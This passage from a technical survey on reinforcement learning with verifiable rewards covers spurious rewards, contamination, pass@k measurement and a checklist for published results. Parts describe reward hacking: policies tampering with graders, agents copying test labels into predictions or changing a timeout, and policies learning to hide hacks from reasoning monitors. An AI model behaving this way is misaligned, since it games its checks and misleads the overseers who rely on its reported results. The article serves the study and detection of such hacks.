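| Unusual language or format | The verifier rejects correct answers in the normal form | Have the oracle check rejected answers in that form |
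| Pass@k falls while pass@1 rises | The policy is narrowing to fewer approaches, or answer keys are wrong | List the problems it no longer solves and check their keys |
| Sudden success on very hard coding tasks | The policy is tampering with the grader | Apply only its source changes to a clean copy and grade that |

These symptoms can become extreme. Gupta and Joshi report that stock openings eventually made up 94% of the outputs in the run that Zhao and colleagues investigated.

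Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's outputs are, is a less reliable sign. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. Entropy fell when they used GRPO's clip and rose when they removed it, but accuracy could improve in either case. On harder problems, entropy fell and accuracy did not improve.

### Detecting hacks automatically

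Nobody can read every rollout of a long run, so a designer may want a language model to look for hacks. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. In one session, the agent copied a test set's correct labels into a model's predictions. In another, it changed a timeout instead of speeding up the code.

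GPT-5.2 did best, with a macro-F1 score of 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it compared several. These scores are not the share of hacks it caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of sessions with and without hacks, so judging sessions one at a time worked badly. Gupta and Joshi add that the score stayed between 0 and 40% for hacks that a detector can recognise only from the meaning of the code. The tested models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

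Detection improved when a group contained more honest sessions, presumably because they gave the detector examples of normal work. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, which a monitor could compare. But late in a hacked run, every attempt in a group may use the same hack. Adding a few rollouts from the starting model would give the monitor honest examples for comparison.

A monitor that reads the policy's reasoning can also miss a hack that the reasoning never mentions. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks at reasoning effort instead, assuming that a loophole lets a policy earn its reward with less thinking. The method worked on mathematics and code, and grouping a dataset by the method's scores helped reveal unknown loopholes. For rubric rewards, Gupta and Joshi cite an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in the experiment with planted judge biases, without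 access to the judge.

Designers should be wary of adding a monitor's output to the reward, because the policy can learn to hide its reward hacking, which makes the monitor less effective.

### Random rewards that raised the score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and set the reward for each response by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in a box by 13.8.

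A coin toss has a J of 0, so the policy should only have drifted. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models behaved more as expected, as random rewards improved them little or made them worse. The gains also depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

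The first version of the paper left the cause of the gains open, but in the February 2026 revision Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping in GRPO. At the usual setting, clipping stops training from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops its rise. Random rewards push each token up and down equally on average, but with clipping the net effect slightly favors tokens the model was already likely to write.

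Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code and then make up its output. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. (In the arithmetic task of Egashira and colleagues, rewarding "python" destroyed the policies' accuracy, but there the code tended to accompany wrong answers.)

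When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, training no longer produced the same steady rise, although repeated runs could go up or down by chance. Chen and colleagues dispute that the clip explains the rise. In their runs it affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. Accuracy also often rose when the clip was removed, and it could fall when the clip was kept.

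**Contamination.** A model may have seen the benchmark's questions and answers before reinforcement learning began. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problem from a newer benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

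Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The two rewards differed in more than correctness, because the correct one gave partial credit for near misses and the random one was always 0 or 1. Still, the result is good evidence that random rewards can't replace correct ones in general.

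**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards, whether or not they have seen the benchmark. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain. But they also say that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination, so this result can't rule contamination out.

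Their theory has a gap as well. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, random rewards cost the correct responses an average of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total advantage, before division by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, that is 4 when half are correct and 0.94 when 15 are. But this loss equals the whole advantage that correct responses would have received from a perfect verifier, so they end up with an average of zero however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but it doesn't explain why accuracy rises.

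A more recent experiment suggests that none of the three explanations is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to compare two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on curated data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so differences in the responses couldn't explain the outcome. When the later checkpoint generated the responses, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9.

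In this experiment, the best run with responses from the earlier checkpoint took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so its score overstates what random rewards achieve alone. The wide spread between runs may also be the instability that Wu and colleagues observed.

The prompt also affects accuracy. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same researchers who ran the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt. This is close to the gain from random rewards, and it needs no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt.

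Contamination and a poor starting prompt probably account for much of the gain on MATH-500, since both are well documented for this model and the gain mostly disappears on newer questions. Clipping is the most disputed explanation. For someone judging a new reward, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 25 points, a random reward would have produced most of that gain.

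### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the untrained policy solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 95% and lowers it on the second to zero.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Pass@256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

This can happen even with a perfect verifier. In groups of 16, about 85% of the groups for the second problem contain no correct solution, so they give no update. Updates from other problems make the policy's usual approaches more likely and can make the rare one that worked even rarer.

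Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, in a range of open models, the untrained model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes the policy better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many of the successes the untrained model reaches only after many attempts are lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

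Wen and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer as a success only if a model judge also accepted the reasoning. Under plain pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was much smaller on MATH-500, and it had none on the science questions in Minerva. The judge had only 8 billion parameters and could be biased towards the style of trained models, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

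Their results for code don't depend on a judge, and guessing a working program is much harder than guessing a number. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, AceReason-Nemotron-7B had a higher pass@k than the model it started from. Yue and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule, though the loss they describe does occur.

Wrong rewards can lower pass@k, but so can correct ones. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys pushed it below the untrained model's level. When pass@k falls, comparing the run with a short run on carefully checked answers can help show whether reward error is the cause. An average can also hide large losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite majority-vote training in which three models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

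### What to ask of a published result

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what future studies should report. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a similar minimum standard. A reader can turn the two lists into these questions:

1. What were the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and at the end of training? An oracle score should also appear beside the training reward.
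2. Which verifier and settings did the study use, and did a different grader score the final test? The way a script extracts answers can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.
3. How well did random rewards and format-only rewards do? For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, much less than the headline gain of 29.1.
4. Does the result hold for several model families? Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.
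5. Is at least one benchmark newer than the model, and did the researchers test for contamination? When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem, it gave the right answer for 58% of MATH-500 and for none of AIME 2025.
6. Did the researchers run at least three seeds and report the spread? On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, the seed and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.
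7. Did the trained and untrained models get the same number of attempts, prompts and sampling settings? Open-RS3-1.5B had a published score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but it scored 30.9% in a standardised test that averaged 32 attempts. Accuracy at several values of k is more informative than a single figure.
8. Did the trained model simply answer more questions? In one test of factual knowledge, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 questions unanswered, and a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.1%.
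9. If a model judge graded the results, how much did the scores change when the researchers reworded the judge's prompt?
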